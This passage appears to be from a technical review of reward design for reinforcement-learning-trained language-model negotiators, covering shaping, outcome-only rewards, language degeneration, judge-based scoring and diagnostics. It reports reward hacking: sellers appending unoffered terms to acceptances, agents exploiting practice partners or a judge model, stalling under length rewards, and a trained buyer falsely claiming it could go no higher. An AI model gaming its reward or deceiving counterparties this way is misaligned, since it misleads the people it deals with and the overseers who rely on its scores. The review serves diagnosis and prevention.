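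Copying the design into bargaining requires some care, because progress in these tasks reaches 1 exactly when the final check passes, whereas the lead isn't tied to reaching a deal. If a designer adds a quarter of the final lead to utility, the failure in E returns 0.125 and a deal at a share c returns 1.5c − 0.25, so the agent prefers E to any deal above $175. Adding a quarter of the counterparty's concession instead is safer. A deal then returns 1.25c, and a failure returns a quarter of the standing offer's value. Accepting an offer always beats losing it, but the agent becomes slightly too willing to hold out. If the standing offer is $150, holding out for $120 becomes worthwhile at a 0.57 chance of getting it, compared with 0.625 under utility alone.

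In a group where every negotiation fails, the weight on the extra term makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then rewards the agent only for extracting concessions. Hu and colleagues consider this safe in their tasks only because their measure of progress is exact. They cite work by Wang (2026) in which GRPO agents collapsed under a poorly aligned shaping term. Compared with an exact measure, a seller's concession is a much weaker sign that a deal is coming. A designer could include the extra term while the agent is failing most of its negotiations and remove it afterwards.

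### Estimating the potential from outcomes

The potential can also come from the training data. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs a group of attempts at the same task and finds the states that several attempts passed through. Two states count as the same if the text the agent sees matches exactly. A state's potential is the average return that followed visits to it. Each action gets credit for the change in potential it caused, compared with other actions from the same state.

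This separates good actions from bad ones within failed attempts. An earlier method, GiGPO, also compares actions from the same state, but it scores each by the outcome of its own run, so actions from failed runs all get equal credit. Zheng and colleagues add their signal to GiGPO's comparison and reduce its weight as the model succeeds more often at the task.

The five dialogues show how this would work in bargaining, without anyone deciding in advance how much a concession is worth. The state is the pair of standing offers, and utility is the only reward. The opening state, $200 against $100, has a potential of 0.075, because most visits to it come from the long failed negotiation in D. The state with the seller at $150 has a potential of 0.24. Before the comparison within each state, the turn in E that brought the seller down earns +0.16, even though the talks later failed. Immediate surrender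 in B earns −0.075, the repetitions in C earn nothing, and C's eventual acceptance earns +0.26.

The published results are good but uneven. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simulated household chores, the method succeeded 93.0% of the time in familiar settings, against 90.2% for GiGPO and 72.8% for ordinary GRPO. In unfamiliar settings it reached 88.7%, behind the 90.2% of HGPO, a newer method related to GiGPO. On a simulated shopping site it scored 75.0%, against 71.5% for HGPO. The potential signal alone reached only 80.3% on the familiar chores, and adding it at full weight whether or not the agent succeeded gave worse results than leaving it out.

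Zheng and colleagues turn the potential differences into a separate training signal and re-estimate the potentials from each batch, so they do not claim that their method preserves the best policy. Exact text matching would rarely work in free conversation because two sellers seldom phrase the same offer identically. Matching on the standing offers avoids that problem but treats a seller who is about to leave the same as one who is ready to sign. The estimates also depend on the current agent's results. If every negotiation in a group ends at $200 or in failure, all the potentials are zero and the method scores a firm opening the same as a surrender.

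## Training on the final outcome alone

A designer can avoid these difficulties by giving the agent no reward until the talks end. The buyer in dialogue E then gets nothing for a concession it never turns into a deal, and no buyer gains by moving its offers back and forth or by stalling once it is ahead. Several groups have trained language-model negotiators this way, or nearly so. Most of their agents improved, some by a wide margin. But training often went through a period of deadlock or cheap deals, and the results depended heavily on the counterparty the agent practised against.

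### The case against scoring each turn

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* argues most directly for leaving out step rewards, because a language-model judge or a rule about concessions fixes in advance how the agent should bargain and could keep it from finding a better way.

The argument is stronger when negotiations cover several terms. The contracts in that paper have 7 to 10 terms, and each side privately weights them differently. A seller can concede a term it barely cares about in exchange for a better price, and both sides may gain. A rule that scores every turn counts the seller's initial concession as a loss.

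The trained sellers also bargained in different ways. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter sellers proposed specific terms in their first message in 26.0% and 2.4% of talks. After training at the higher of two learning rates, they did so in 99.7% and 76.6%. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained slightly more than either of them but opened this way in only 20.7% of talks. The researchers chose these measures after seeing the results, and they caution that the openings may not have caused the gains. Still, a reward for ambitious openings would have pushed the smaller model towards a habit that its gains apparently didn't depend on.

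The objection applies only partly to a potential-based reward, though such a reward can still influence what an agent learns in a short training run. Rewarding only the final outcome also leaves some assumptions about strategy in place. The agent starts with the tendencies of a model trained to be helpful and practises against counterparties the designer chose, and the designer still has to decide what reward to give for a failed negotiation.

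### A buyer that passed through deadlock

Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer with its share of the surplus, or 0 if the talks broke down. An offer above the budget or a badly formatted message ended the talks with a reward of −1. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 802 products against an untrained copy of the same model, and they blocked any seller reply that went below cost so that the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

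The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases. It started by opening close to its budget and learned over the first 12 iterations to open much lower. Between iterations 12 and 20, it opened so low that sellers kept refusing. The talks grew longer, the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and more talks ended in a deal. From iteration 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again but still closed about 90% of talks where a deal was possible. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to better persuasion over longer conversations.

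A small calculation suggests why GRPO can get stuck in such a deadlock and later escape it. Suppose all eight talks in a group open with the same extreme offer. Six fail, and two end in deals worth 0.9 of the surplus. Each deal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. These add up to zero, so training doesn't discourage the opening they share, even though it fails three times out of four. Now replace one failure with a talk that opened more mildly and ended in a deal worth 0.5. The mild talk gets +0.55, and the seven extreme ones get a total of −0.55. The agent recovers only if it still tries milder openings now and then. A penalty for breakdown would strengthen this correction, but it would also push the agent towards accepting poor offers.

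Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 products that it had not seen in training, with the untrained model as seller.

| Buyer | Average reward | Talks ending in a deal | Share of surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | 0.24 |
| 30B model, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.44 |

Training also nearly eliminated offers above the budget, which fell from 10.35% of talks to 0.10%.

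The trained buyer did worse against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had never faced. It reached a deal in 75.0% of talks, while GPT-5.4 as buyer reached one in 91.4%. The trained buyer still earned more, but the size of its lead is unclear because Liu and colleagues give 0.408 as both its average reward and its share of the surplus per deal. Those figures can't both be right if a quarter of the talks earned nothing. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the average reward is at most 0.31, still well above the 0.18 reported for GPT-5.4.

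In one of their transcripts, the trained buyer had a budget of $56. It opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, falsely saying that it could go no higher. The seller accepted. The untrained buyer had opened at $50 for the same product and jumped to $56 on its second turn. A reward computed from the price is the same whether the buyer reached that price by bluffing or by honest argument.

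### A seller that passed through cheap deals

The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* learned in nearly the opposite order. It negotiates with three buyers at once, whose budgets are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. It doesn't know which buyer has which budget, and it has too few messages to bargain fully with all three. Its reward is its share of the margin between its cost and the list price, capped at 1, with 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule. The buyers are copies of a model already trained to bargain using Liu and colleagues' method, so they don't give in easily.

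In the first 12 updates, the seller mainly learned not to sell at a loss. The share of talks that ended because it named a price below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%. Between updates 12 and 30, its agreement rate rose from 46% to 62%, but it contacted fewer buyers and sold to whichever one was closest to accepting, at a price near its cost. It learned to sound out the buyers, identify the one with the largest budget and hold out for a higher price only after update 30. By update 72, 97% of its deals were with that buyer, and its share of the margin had risen from about 0.07 to 0.68.

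Testing this seller at update 30 would have shown an agent making cheap concessions, even though the reward gave no credit for agreement beyond the price. The agents' starting points probably explain much of the difference in order. Liu and colleagues' buyer already closed 73% of its talks before training, so getting a better price was the quickest way to raise its reward. The seller had closed fewer than half, so any deal above cost was an improvement. Stopping either run early would have produced a poor negotiator and a misleading judgment of the reward.

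### Gains at four model sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a seller receives a reward equal to its utility if a deal closes and −0.3 if none does, minus small penalties for malformed messages and long talks. Utility ranges from 0 for the seller's worst contract to 1 for its best. The code applies the −0.3 at the first turn and adds 0.3 back with the final reward, so a dialogue cut short by a technical limit counts as a failure, while the total for a completed dialogue stays the same.

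The researchers trained four Gemma 4 models against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then ran 1,152 negotiations for each version against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The scores below are average utility, with each failure counted as −0.3.

| Seller's size | Untrained | Trained at the base learning rate | Trained at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
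| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the base rate, the researchers measured gains of 0.001, 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078, from the smallest model to the largest. They could not distinguish the smallest gain from zero. The trend with size is uncertain because they trained each version only once and the two smaller models have a different architecture. The gains are small compared with the differences between models. The untrained 12-billion-parameter seller scored higher than either of the two smaller models did after training.

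Tripling the learning rate raised the small model's gain from 0.001 to 0.037 in about half as many updates, so this small model could learn from final outcomes without step rewards. Training at the base rate had barely changed the model. A designer should therefore try a higher rate before adding a step reward, though the researchers acknowledge that turn-level shaping might change the small-model result again.

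The payoff for failure also affects these results. At the base rate, the smallest seller raised its utility per deal from 0.469 to 0.496, but its agreement rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%. With failure scored at −0.3, the two changes almost cancel. With failure scored at 0, average utility over the same talks would rise by about 0.01. The penalty also changes what the agent learns. Holding out for $120 instead of taking a sure $150 requires a 0.73 chance of success with the penalty, compared with 0.625 without it.

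The final reward didn't require the sellers to find trades that helped both sides, but it didn't stop them from doing so. At the base rate, about nine-tenths of what the two larger sellers gained on deals came from the buyer's losses. At the higher rate, roughly half did, and the rest was new value.

### When reinforcement learning undoes firmness

Bergemann and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with their reward, which is the agent's share of the surplus plus points for well-formed actions and consistent offers.

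In the first stage of training, the models learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, which made them firmer, but GRPO then undid this. Against GPT-4.1, the practice opponent, the 8-billion-parameter buyer ended with slightly less than the 22.4% of the surplus per deal it had captured before any training. Against o3-mini, which it had not practised against, its share rose from 11.2% to 36.1% after imitation and fell to 11.6% after GRPO. Both the gain and the loss were largest on the cheapest fifth of items, where imitation raised the buyer's share against o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5% and GRPO returned it to about its original level.

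Before training, the 14-billion-parameter seller reached agreement with GPT-4.1 in 97.3% of talks where a good deal existed. Imitation training lowered that rate, and the large gain under GRPO mostly restored it. Counting failed talks as zero, the seller's average share across those talks rose only from 0.38 to 0.40 over the two stages of training.

Bergemann and colleagues blame a tie in reward between walking away and accepting a deal that breaks the agent's own limit. Liu and colleagues' reward avoids this tie because their buyer loses 1 point for an offer above its budget. The projects also differ in model size, opponent and starting point. The points for form may matter most, because an agent can collect them without getting a good price, whereas Liu and colleagues' buyer earns a positive reward only if it gets a good price.

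### What the agent can still exploit

A reward given only at the end is only as reliable as the code that records the deal. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the training program let a seller add terms to its acceptance and closed the contract on those terms, so a seller could "accept" something the buyer had never offered. The test program ignored added terms, but sellers still wrote them. They appear in at most 5% of closing acceptances by untrained sellers and by those trained at the base rate, 5–10% for the three larger sellers trained at triple that rate, and 56% for a 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times that rate. The researchers list this as a difference between training and testing, not as an exploit, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had rewarded adding terms.

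The seller trained at ten times the base rate also learned to exploit its practice partners. Its score rose by 0.050 overall, but nearly all of the gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. It gained 0.112 against Terra and lost 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, though that loss was too small to distinguish from zero. In its failed talks, it repeated one refusal for all twelve of its turns, and its prose had shrunk to stock phrases. It had learned to refuse concessions because the training buyers often gave in, even though no step reward encouraged it to stall.

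Researchers encountered this problem before large language models. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, examined a common way to train agents for Deal or No Deal. A designer trains a small neural network to imitate human dialogues, makes two copies, and trains one, the learner, by reinforcement learning against the other, which stays fixed. The learner's reward is the number of points it wins. About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so the fixed copy had learned to agree to almost anything. In one example it accepted a deal that gave it 0 points out of 10 and the learner 8. The learner so had little reason to compromise, and when Chawla and colleagues paired it with a copy of itself, both sides kept repeating their demands.

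They then had people negotiate with each of six agents, in about 100 conversations per agent. One agent had been trained with only its own points as the reward. Another had practised with the same partner but lost 0.75 points of reward for each point of difference between the two sides' scores.

| Agent's reward | Talks without agreement | Agent's points per deal | Agent's points, failures as 0 | Person's points, failures as 0 |
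|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 19.79% | 6.96 | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Own points minus a charge for inequality | 5.15% | 6.32 | 5.99 | 5.72 |

The selfish agent did better in the deals it closed but lost that advantage through walkaways. Across the six agents, the choice of reward had a statistically significant effect on how much the people earned, but not on the agents' own points.

Chawla and colleagues also tried changing the practice partner instead of the reward, training new agents against ones that had already learned to be selfish or fair. Both sides scored zero for any dialogue that reached 20 utterances. Practising with a fair partner didn't help the selfish agent, which averaged 5.20 points with people. They concluded that the most successful agent was one with a selfish reward that had also learned to avoid walkaways. Agents can therefore learn to compromise from a reward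 at the end, but they have to experience the failures that make compromise worthwhile. Liu and colleagues' buyer experienced such failures during its deadlock, because its sellers refused extreme offers.

### Shaped and unshaped rewards side by side

The main drawback of leaving out step rewards is slow learning. Suppose utility varies between talks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one kind of reply raises the average by 0.05. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 290 talks with that reply and 290 without it. If the seller's next offer reflected the whole effect and had a standard deviation of only 0.1, 32 talks of each kind would be enough. In practice the next offer rarely reflects the whole effect, because a firm reply may help three turns later or drive the seller away. Step rewards therefore speed up learning but measure something slightly different from the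 final outcome.

None of the four language-model bargaining projects described above trained a matching agent with step rewards to see whether the speed is worth it. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) did compare rewards, but in rock-paper-scissors. Their 3-billion-parameter model talked with a fixed opponent before choosing its move. They barred it from playing paper so it would have to use the conversation to win. They trained every version with GRPO and changed only the reward.

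| Reward | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 49.1% |
| Game result only | 41.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Game result and accurate prediction of the opponent | 21.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% |
| Game result and influence over the opponent | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Game result, influence and natural wording | 56.9% | 26.1% | 17.1% |

Adding one extra reward to the game result raised the win rate by 14 percentage points, but adding a reward for predicting the opponent lowered it by 20. The prediction reward made the model better at anticipating its opponent, yet the model won about half as often as it did when trained on the game result alone.

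The influence reward probably succeeded because it stays close to the real objective. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues obtained the opponent model's probability of playing each move and calculated the best average result available against those probabilities. That resembles the ideal potential, which is the best return still obtainable from the current state. But they describe it as an additional reward rather than a change in potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it preserves the best policy. The comparison also has no error bars, and the game involves a single hidden move, which is very different from a series of public offers.

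*GameTalk* also includes a bargaining game, in which a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a price. The buyer's share of the surplus rose from 0.38 without training to 0.75 with GRPO and 0.82 with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Every trained buyer in the main results received the extra rewards for influence and wording, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

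A proper test would train two versions of the same model against the same sellers, one on utility alone and the other on utility plus changes in the lead. The second would have to credit each turn separately. Both would need several training runs and a test against sellers from another model family.

Without such a test, it is better to start with the final reward alone, provided that the untrained agent sometimes reaches a deal. If half of its negotiations fail, only 0.4% of groups of eight negotiations contain no deal. If 90% fail, 43% of groups contain no deal, and this is where a step reward can help most.

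## Keeping the language from degenerating

A trained agent can bargain well even as its language degenerates, meaning that its turns become repetitive, empty or unreadable. For example, the buyer in dialogue A might move to $150 at turn 3 in a message that opens with the same stock phrase as all its others and ends in a stray bracket. The buyer in dialogue C could have the opposite fault, repeating $100 at each of its idle turns but giving a fresh, fluent reason each time.

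Utility, the net reward and the lead depend only on the offers and the outcome. Two dialogues with the same offers and outcome therefore earn the same reward, whatever their wording. Wording affects the reward only if it changes what the counterparty does, but a language model may keep negotiating after a garbled message that would make a person leave.

Because GRPO credits every word of a dialogue equally, it can also reinforce phrasing by chance. If two dialogues in a group of eight end in a deal and both happen to open with the same phrase, that phrase becomes more likely even if it had nothing to do with the result. These chance effects should roughly cancel over many updates, but an agent trained with a high learning rate may settle on the phrase before they do.

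### Drift in an early negotiator

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 human dialogues for the game of that name. They used the training method that Chawla and colleagues later examined, in which an agent first trained by imitation then learns from the points it scores against a frozen partner. They froze the partner because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both learned at once. For the same reason, they followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on the human dialogues.

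These measures didn't entirely remove the drift. After reinforcement learning, the agent's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that rise may come from a change in strategy, since an agent that bargains harder says different things.

Training raised the agent's average score against the frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of talks ending in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that agents pursuing points tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the partner than on people.

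A version that also simulated possible continuations before speaking tended to open messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, partners rarely kept bargaining after those words, so the agent may have learned that they would help its offer succeed. Reward code that detects acceptance from such words might also record a deal that nobody made.

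### Choosing the move before the words

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to the choice of negotiating move but not to the wording. A parser turns each incoming message into a coarse act, such as propose(price=150). A manager chooses the next act from fewer than ten types, with prices sorted into bins. A generator then finds a sentence that people used in a similar context and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it cannot alter the generator's stock of sentences.

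He et al. collected 6,682 human dialogues about items listed on Craigslist and compared this design with a network that wrote its messages word by word. Each agent first learned to imitate people, then practised against a frozen partner with one of three rewards. The utility reward was 1 at the agent's target price and 0 midway between the listing price and the buyer's target. The fairness reward favoured equal outcomes, and the length reward was the number of utterances in the dialogue. Failing to agree earned −1 under all three.

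Crowd workers then negotiated with the agents and rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether it had shown reasonable human behaviour. The utility figures appear to cover only completed deals, since an agent that agreed in 22% of its talks could not otherwise average 1.00.

| Agent on Craigslist items | Human-likeness | Talks agreed | Utility per deal | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | 7.8 |
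| Acts, imitation only | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | 14.0 |
| Acts with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | 11.4 |
| Word by word, utility reward | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Acts, utility reward | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Word by word, fairness reward | 1.8 | 75% | −0.62 | 9.4 |
| Acts, fairness reward | 3.0 | 68% | −0.28 | 7.1 |
| Word by word, length reward | 1.9 | 85% | −0.79 | 13.8 |
| Acts, length reward | 3.0 | 40% | 0.89 | 11.8 |

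The language of the word-by-word agents degenerated under reinforcement learning. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the utility agent's messages, and three made up all the messages of the fairness and length agents. The utility agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The agents that chose acts stayed much closer to their earlier level of human-likeness.

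The separation did not prevent poor bargaining. The act-based utility agent refused to compromise because its frozen partner often gave in after a few turns of insistence, but people became annoyed. With each failure counted as −1, as in training, its average reward with people works out at −0.56, down from −0.11 before reinforcement learning. The best-rated agent learned only its choice of acts from human data. It followed hand-written rules to split the difference and refuse anything beyond its limit.

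The length reward gives agents a very direct incentive to stall. With it, the word-by-word agent repeated generic sentences until the other side submitted a price. The act-based agent's messages were readable, but it stalled too. It asked more questions, which made up 42.4% of its messages as a buyer, compared with 30.2% for other models, and it put off submitting an offer even after the two sides had agreed on one. Its Craigslist talks with people were still shorter than before reinforcement learning, possibly because more people gave up. In Deal or No Deal, the same reward lengthened its talks from 7.0 utterances to 11.0.

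Long and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues for the observation that reinforcement learning on whole messages tends to produce repetition or "meaningless concessions that exploit the reward signal". He and colleagues report the repetition but not the concessions. They use "degenerate" for language that is ungrammatical or repetitive, and their utility-trained agents conceded too little. They do describe one agent as agreeing too easily, but it generated text word by word and was trained only to imitate people, so it had no reward to exploit.

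The word-by-word length agent comes closest to matching the later summary, since its utility of −0.79 means it gave away most of the price. But its reward didn't depend on the price, and the act-based agent with the same reward averaged 0.89, so the experiment is weak evidence that a reward leads agents to make cheap concessions.

Coarse acts also leave out much of what people bargain over. In the Craigslist dialogues, people offered free delivery or asked the seller to include extra items, but the acts record only the price. The manager would treat a $225 deal with delivery the same as a $225 deal without it.

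A language model can now write the sentences instead of retrieving them. In *TERMS-Bench*, a program sets the simulated counterparty's decision and price, then a language model expresses them in a given tone, so the wording cannot change the economic outcome. Using this method for the agent being trained would keep its language stable, but the agent could no longer learn persuasion, which Liu and colleagues credited with part of their buyer's success.

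EmoDistill separates choosing an emotion from writing the message, but that split doesn't give this protection, because the same model writes both the message and the offer. Training that model can therefore change the prices along with the wording.

### Stock phrases and leaked code

The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* also state their moves separately from their prose, writing two or three sentences for the buyer and then an action in code. But one model writes both parts, and GRPO reinforces the prose along with the action. The language of some sellers deteriorated even though their reward included no step term.

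The worst case was the 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the base learning rate. In 91.6% of its turns, a fragment of the action code appeared in the prose the buyer read. It began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", compared with 16.1% before training. It also sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". It still reached a deal in 87.6% of its negotiations, so most of these faults evidently didn't keep its language-model buyers from agreeing.

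The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at three times the base rate had a milder problem. It started 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for the version trained at the base rate. Both trained 12-billion-parameter sellers repeated their most common opening even more often, in 37.6% and 39.6% of turns. In car sales, which were not part of training, the same 31-billion-parameter seller also opened as if it were the buyer in 78.1% of talks, compared with 14.1% for the base-rate version. The program that detected this flagged 87.5% of openings by the untrained 2.3-billion-parameter seller, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

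Training can change an agent's wording without degrading it. Hua and colleagues found that training raised the share of messages with firm phrases such as "final offer" from 3% to 23% in Craigslist negotiations and from 2% to 43% in a job-interview game, though the messages generally stayed courteous. The 31-billion-parameter seller with the stock openings averaged 7.3 turns per negotiation instead of 10.7, and 54.1% of its closing turns named the concession it was trading. Its repeated openings therefore don't show that the rest of its messages were empty.

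One of the two safeguards in the sellers' training was a penalty of up to 0.05 for malformed turns, but it applied only when the program could not read the action. In testing, that happened in 2.8% of the worst seller's turns, which would mean a penalty of about 0.001 per negotiation. Penalizing every turn with leaked code would have raised that to 0.046, close to the 0.050 that training added to the seller's score.

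The other safeguard was a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Training multiplies this drift by a coefficient, here 0.04, and subtracts the result from the objective. If the chance of opening with "I appreciate" rises from 16.1% to 53.4%, the phrase becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the penalty on it is roughly 0.04 × ln 3.3, or 0.05. A successful dialogue often has an advantage of around 1 in GRPO, so the penalty does little to discourage the phrase.

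The amount of drift didn't identify the worst language either. The 31-billion-parameter seller with the stock openings leaked no code and left no placeholders unfilled, but it had drifted further than the seller that leaked code (0.437 compared with 0.313). Drift averages changes over all words, so a better way of arguing can produce the same figure as a bad habit.

### Scoring the words with a judge

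A language-model judge can score the wording directly. Long and colleagues instruct theirs to reward concrete proposals and arguments that fit the scenario, and to mark down vagueness, repetition and capitulation, so the rubric covers both language and bargaining. They also apply a KL penalty that keeps the negotiating agent close to its imitation-trained version.

The agent may then learn to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. A judge of the same size compared each prediction with the real reply, scoring how similar its meaning was and how much of the information it included. Training with GRPO raised the total score to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

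The replies became less human as the scores rose. The model wrote overlong messages, restated details, asked needless questions, copied recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Two people compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations. The judge-trained versions never won, whereas the untrained model won 36.5% of comparisons.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a length-based reward, but they report that this "introduced other hacks". Their task had no prices or opposing interests, so negotiating agents may not develop exactly the same faults. But a negotiator can also learn which phrases a judge likes without becoming more persuasive.

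A stronger judge helps: the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, though it was too expensive to use throughout training. Even so, its style scores correlated at only 0.35 with human ratings on 50 examples. A simple program can catch word-for-word repetition more reliably than a judge, but it would miss the rephrased demands that people disliked in the Deal or No Deal experiments.

Gandhi and colleagues had much better results when they trained the model to make the real human replies more likely. Its replies then won 47.25% of comparisons, or 49.75% when it also learned to reason before answering. A negotiator trained only this way would learn human bargaining habits along with human language, and Lewis and colleagues found that their imitation-trained agent compromised too readily. They mixed updates on points with updates on human dialogues, which is a way to gain some bargaining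 skill while keeping some of the human language.

### Combining several kinds of reward

*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines three sources of reward for an agent that calls hotel managers on behalf of Fliggy, an online travel agency owned by Alibaba, and asks them to lower room prices. The main score comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of better and worse replies. A language-model judge checks the conduct of the call, and a set of rules checks for faults such as mixed languages, leaked reasoning, overlong replies and repeated scripts.

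Their method, called REPO, adds the judge's score to the rules' score and limits the result, E, to between −100 and 100. The total reward is then

total = M + |M| × E / 100,

where M is the reward model's score. If the agent asks the hotel to confirm something it has already confirmed, the judge deducts 30, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.4 or a score of −2 to −2.6. This corrects a fault that the preference data encouraged. The data contained many examples of persuasion, so the agent could go on negotiating after the hotel had agreed.

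The rubric also penalizes surrender, but it deducts only 20 points when the agent accepts a price above its limit. A surrender with a positive score from the reward model keeps 80% of that score, while a needless confirmation keeps 70%. Even the largest deduction can only reduce a positive score to zero. A smaller positive reward can still discourage a reply, because training compares rewards with an estimate of the agent's usual reward. But the size of the penalty depends on how highly the reward model scores the surrender.

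The rubric also tells the judge to give a new reply a score of zero, meaning no deduction, if earlier turns of the dialogue already contain faults. This avoids blaming the reply for earlier mistakes, but the judge then does not penalize a new repetition in such a dialogue.

Zeng and colleagues had three experts rate 30 real conversations from 1 to 5. REPO averaged 4.63, compared with 4.30 for GRPO and 3.43 for the untrained model. The experts found at least one excellent reply in 20 of the REPO conversations and 13 of the GRPO ones. REPO also fixed 75.56% of 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes in them, without introducing another problem, versus 44.44% for GRPO.

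REPO uses no KL penalty. When Zeng and colleagues added a reference model to their GRPO comparison, the model failed to learn, possibly because the penalty, which had been too weak to stop code leaking from the small seller, was too restrictive here. They instead review failures after deployment, then add a rule or change the judge's instructions and continue training. This can correct a fault quickly, but only after somebody notices it.

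In a live test with 9,653 customer conversations, hotels responded to the agent's first message in 58.86% of calls, up from 46.72% with the company's older dialogue system. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, which Zeng and colleagues describe as comparable to human staff. The test compared the agent with the older system, not with a language model trained with a simpler reward, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from combining the three sources.

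## Checking a trained negotiator for cheap concessions and stalling

A designer can look for these faults in the reward code before training, in the logs during training, and in the trained agent's negotiations with new counterparties. Checking the reward code takes the least compute because it needs no language model.

### Scripted buyers before training

The designer writes a few simple buyers as lists of offers, runs them against an equally simple seller, and checks whether ranking the buyers by return gives the same order as ranking them by utility. The set should include a buyer that accepts at once, one that repeats a single offer, one that hardens its offer and later goes back to the earlier one, and one that bargains normally. The designer keeps the decay weight and the outcome reward on during these runs, because many faults come from how the reward's parts combine.

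Suppose the seller opens at $200 and comes down $5 a turn until it reaches $150 at turn 10, then stays there. The table applies Long and colleagues' formula, counting acceptances as moves. They did not publish totals like these.

| Scripted buyer | Final price | Utility | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | $200 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Raises its offer $5 a turn, meets the seller at turn 10 | $150 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
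| Repeats $100, accepts at turn 27 | $150 | 0.5 | 2.36 |
| Drops to $50 at turn 2, returns to $100 at turn 26, accepts at turn 27 | $150 | 0.5 | 2.76 |
| Repeats $100 until the talks fail | none | 0 | −1.59 |

Of the three buyers that pay the same price, the one that bargains normally gets the lowest return. When scripts get the same utility, their returns should differ only for a reason the designer can state, such as a preference for short talks. Here the reward favours the longest talks and the most pointless moves, so the designer should fix it before training.

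This seller never walks out, so the designer needs a second seller to see how a large bonus discourages risk. If a buyer refuses $150 at turn 10, the second seller drops to $120 at turn 15 three times out of four and otherwise leaves. Holding out then has the higher average utility, but settling has the higher return, 2.08 against an average of 1.45 for holding out.

Scripts only catch the exploits that somebody thought of writing down, which is why the designer also has to watch the training run.

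### What to record during training

The most important precaution is to plot return and utility separately, using the same validation scenarios each time. It also helps to split the return into the total of the step rewards and the outcome reward. If the step total keeps rising while utility stays flat, the step term is the part to check.

Utility also splits into the deal rate multiplied by the average value per deal. Zhang and colleagues use the same split in TERMS-Bench, their test of bargaining models. The same drop in utility can come from a lower deal rate or a lower value per deal, and the two problems need opposite fixes.

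A long negotiation may be productive, so it is useful to count idle turns, in which neither side changes its price, as well as total turns. The scripted buyer that repeats $100 until turn 27 holds the same offer for 26 turns, but the seller is still lowering its price during the first ten, so only the other 16 are idle. To detect movement back and forth, the designer can add up the sizes of all the agent's price changes and compare the total with the net change. The buyer that drops to $50 and returns moves $150 in total to end up $50 from where it started.

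| Pattern over training | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Deal rate rises or stays high while value per deal and turns fall | Cheap concession |
| Turns and idle turns rise while value per deal does not | Stalling |
| Value per deal rises, but the deal rate falls by more | Holding out too long |
| Total movement grows much faster than net movement | Moving offers back and forth |
| Utility rises against the practice partner and nowhere else | Exploiting that partner |
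| Return jumps while offers and final prices barely change | Error in the scoring code |

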